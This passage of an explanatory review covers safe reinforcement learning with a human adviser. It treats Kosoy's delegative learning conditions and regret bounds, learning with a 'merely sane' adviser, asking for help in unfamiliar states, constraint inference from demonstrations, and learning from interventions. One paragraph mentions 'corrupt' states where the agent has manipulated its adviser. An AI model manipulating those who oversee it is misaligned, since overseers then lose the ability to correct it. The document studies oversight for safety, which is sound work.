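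In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent has three buttons. One leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. Another gives a reward of 0 but does no harm, and the last gives a reward of 1 every time. An agent that never presses an untested button earns nothing, while one that presses a button at random has a one in three chance of ending in the trap.

Even if this agent could see its rewards, it could expect only about half of the possible total. It finds the rewarding button immediately with probability ⅓. If it finds the harmless one instead, it has to choose between the other two, one of which is the trap, so its overall chance of finding the rewarding button is ⅓ + ⅓ × ½ = ½. The agent can't improve with practice, because it never gets a second attempt.

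Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that no mistake is fatal or that the agent can start again. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms that rely on these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

With an adviser, the agent can delegate for a while, count which button the adviser presses most often, and press that one from then on. It finds the rewarding button without seeing a reward, and it never has to learn which of the other two is the trap.

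### How careful the adviser has to be

This works only if the adviser is good enough. The required condition is

P(a | h) ≤ exp(β × [Q(h, a) − V(h)]) × maxₐ′ P(a′ | h)

where h is the history so far, V(h) is the best achievable value from that point, and Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. In words, if an action would lose an amount Δ of value, the adviser's favourite action must be at least e^(βΔ) times as likely. A noisily rational human satisfies this condition, and a larger β means a more careful one.

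Kosoy proved that regret approaches zero as t grows if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The agent needs a list of hypotheses about the environment, the reward and the adviser. The list can be infinite, but it must include the true hypothesis.

The exponent comes from balancing the loss from acting alone against the loss from delegating. In the proof, the agent acts alone when some action has an expected loss below t^(−1/3)/β, and otherwise delegates to the adviser. Over about t steps, the loss from acting alone is therefore at most about t^(2/3)/β. The agent delegates on about t^(2/3) steps, and the adviser's imperfect choices add a loss of about 1/β each time, so the total loss from delegating is also about t^(2/3)/β. Both losses vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

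Suppose t is 1,000, so t^(2/3) is 100, and the adviser's β is also 100. In the three-button example, this adviser can waste nearly half of its steps, pressing the harmless button 47.5% of the time and the rewarding one 52.5%, but it must press the fatal trap button less than once in 10⁴³ presses. The agent shouldn't delegate forever, because it would then earn only slightly more than half of the possible reward.

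The human in the cart task falls far short of this standard. They press the wrong button a quarter as often as the right one, so β would be only about 1.4 if a wrong press led to a trap. Even an adviser who chose the trap 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 delegated steps.

A reader of the original post objected that a noisily rational adviser gives every action a nonzero probability, so the agent must sometimes end up in a trap. If the probability of entering the trap is fixed, the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. Kosoy replied that the theorem uses a different agent and adviser for each value of t, and that the probability of entering the trap approaches zero as t grows.

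The reply answers the mathematical objection, but it assumes that advisers become more careful as the consequences of a mistake last longer. People probably do to some extent, though tiredness and slips presumably limit this. The theorem doesn't cover an adviser with a fixed rate of fatal errors.

Kosoy also acknowledges that the condition in effect requires the adviser to know the true environment, which is unrealistic. But some such knowledge is unavoidable, because if an action is fatal in one possible world and essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, no agent can be sure of doing well in both. If the adviser has only beliefs about the environment, but they are well calibrated and the agent treats them that way, the agent eventually does as well as those beliefs allow.

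The adviser must also avoid "corrupt" states, in which the advice is no longer useful, for example because someone has sabotaged the communication channel or the agent has manipulated the adviser. The theorem requires the adviser to act as if the agent would behave as badly as possible after any such event. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, since by then the agent might have learned enough to continue safely on its own.

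### A "merely sane" adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent see the reward and requires less skill from the adviser. A "sane" adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes a nearly optimal action with probability greater than some small ε. The first condition is stricter than before, because even a one in 10⁴³ chance of entering a trap violates it.

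This strictness lets the agent treat any action the adviser might take as safe. The 2019 paper uses this in an algorithm for environments with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses:

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its belief and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis for a stretch of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it delegates.
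3. It updates its belief using the adviser's choices and everything else it observes, and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

The belief-space safety filter also sets aside unlikely hypotheses, but Kosoy's regret bound includes the risk of discarding the truth.

An agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proved that regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Looking 16 times as far ahead therefore halves the bound on regret and only doubles the number of delegations.

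The constant can be very large, however. It includes the fourth root of

N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + number of actions) × (τ + 1)

where N is the number of hypotheses and τ measures the cost of non-fatal mistakes. With ten hypotheses, three actions and ε = 0.1, the bound says nothing useful until the agent looks at least 30 million steps ahead, even if the remaining unspecified factor is only 1. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the paper has no experiments to show whether it does.

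The main theorems in these later results also assume that the reward function is the same under every hypothesis, so there is no hidden goal to infer and the agent learns only about the environment and its dangers. Only the original version learns the goal from the adviser too, and it needs the adviser to favour better actions as well as avoid traps.

Kosoy called a related version of the sanity condition "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", partly because the agent has no role in preventing catastrophes if the adviser can already avoid them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the adviser couldn't handle alone.

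### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A finite list of states is a serious limitation, since an agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states by assuming that an action the adviser would choose in one state has similar consequences in similar states. When considering an action, the agent looks for the most similar past state in which it asked for help and the adviser chose that action. If even that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks again.

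The agent never sees a reward and doesn't infer a goal. It learns to choose as the adviser would, so its regret is measured against the adviser's policy instead of the best possible one.

| Version | Does the agent see the reward? | What the adviser must do | What the agent's performance approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning (2017) | No | Make mistakes exponentially less often the more they cost | The best policy |
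| "Merely sane" adviser (2017, 2019) | Yes | Never enter a trap, and sometimes choose well | The best policy |
| Asking for help in unfamiliar states (2025) | No | Choose an action when asked | The adviser's own performance |

Plaut and colleagues proved that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds on both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a state. Halving the bounds takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, but about four million times as many if n is 10. The researchers say the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage", partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

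### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

An agent may also be able to learn about dangers from recordings of someone who avoided them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that inverse constraint learning, unlike IRL, takes the reward as known and looks for the limits an expert respects.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations. They reason that an optimal expert would have taken any path that earned more reward unless it broke a constraint. Their system first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results, and trains a network to mark the paths that earn more reward as unsafe.

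They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks. It reduced the average number of steps that broke the hidden constraint by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also used data from possibly unsafe behaviour. In the best case, the number fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps. Even that rate would be too high if each violation could be fatal.

The reasoning also depends on knowing the goal. If the agent knows that a person wants to reach cell 7 as soon as possible, and the person takes a longer route to avoid a particular cell, that cell is probably dangerous. If the agent doesn't know the goal, it can't rule out that the person had an errand on the longer route. A shortcut would also look forbidden if the expert had overlooked it.

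*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also assumes that the agent can observe the task reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier methods generally need some way to separate the task from safety. It instead uses people's preferences that mix several unknown objectives.

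### Learning from interventions

A person can also watch the agent and stop it when it does something unacceptable. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this can teach an agent what to avoid without teaching it what to do. In a landing game, a simulated expert stopped the spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

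Their remedy is to start from a policy that already encodes some information about the task, such as one trained by imitation, and penalise the agent both for interventions and for departing from that policy. This agent learned to land. When the researchers instead started from a policy learned only from interventions, further training barely changed its success rate. So the agent could learn about the dangers from interventions, but needed another source of information about the goal. All the experts in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method handles the inconsistency of real people.

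Interventions also require someone to notice the danger in time, whereas a delegating agent has to recognise for itself when to ask. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second agent to decide when and how to intervene in a robot's training, but still relies on a human to take over as a last resort.

### Having an adviser available

The delegation guarantees apply in the long run, and the agent needs an adviser throughout, even if its requests become rare. Nobody can schedule the requests, because they come when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the adviser could be a doctor overseeing a surgical robot or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The doctor seems more realistic, because a surgical robot can often pause, while a car at speed may need an answer faster than an inattentive driver can give one.

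The adviser must also be able to do what the agent delegates, which is often impossible for the people who most need assistance. Someone with severe paralysis can't take over a robot arm in a difficult moment. A carer might be able to, but may not know which cup the person wants. The agent could learn the dangers from the carer but would still have to infer the goal from the person it is helping.
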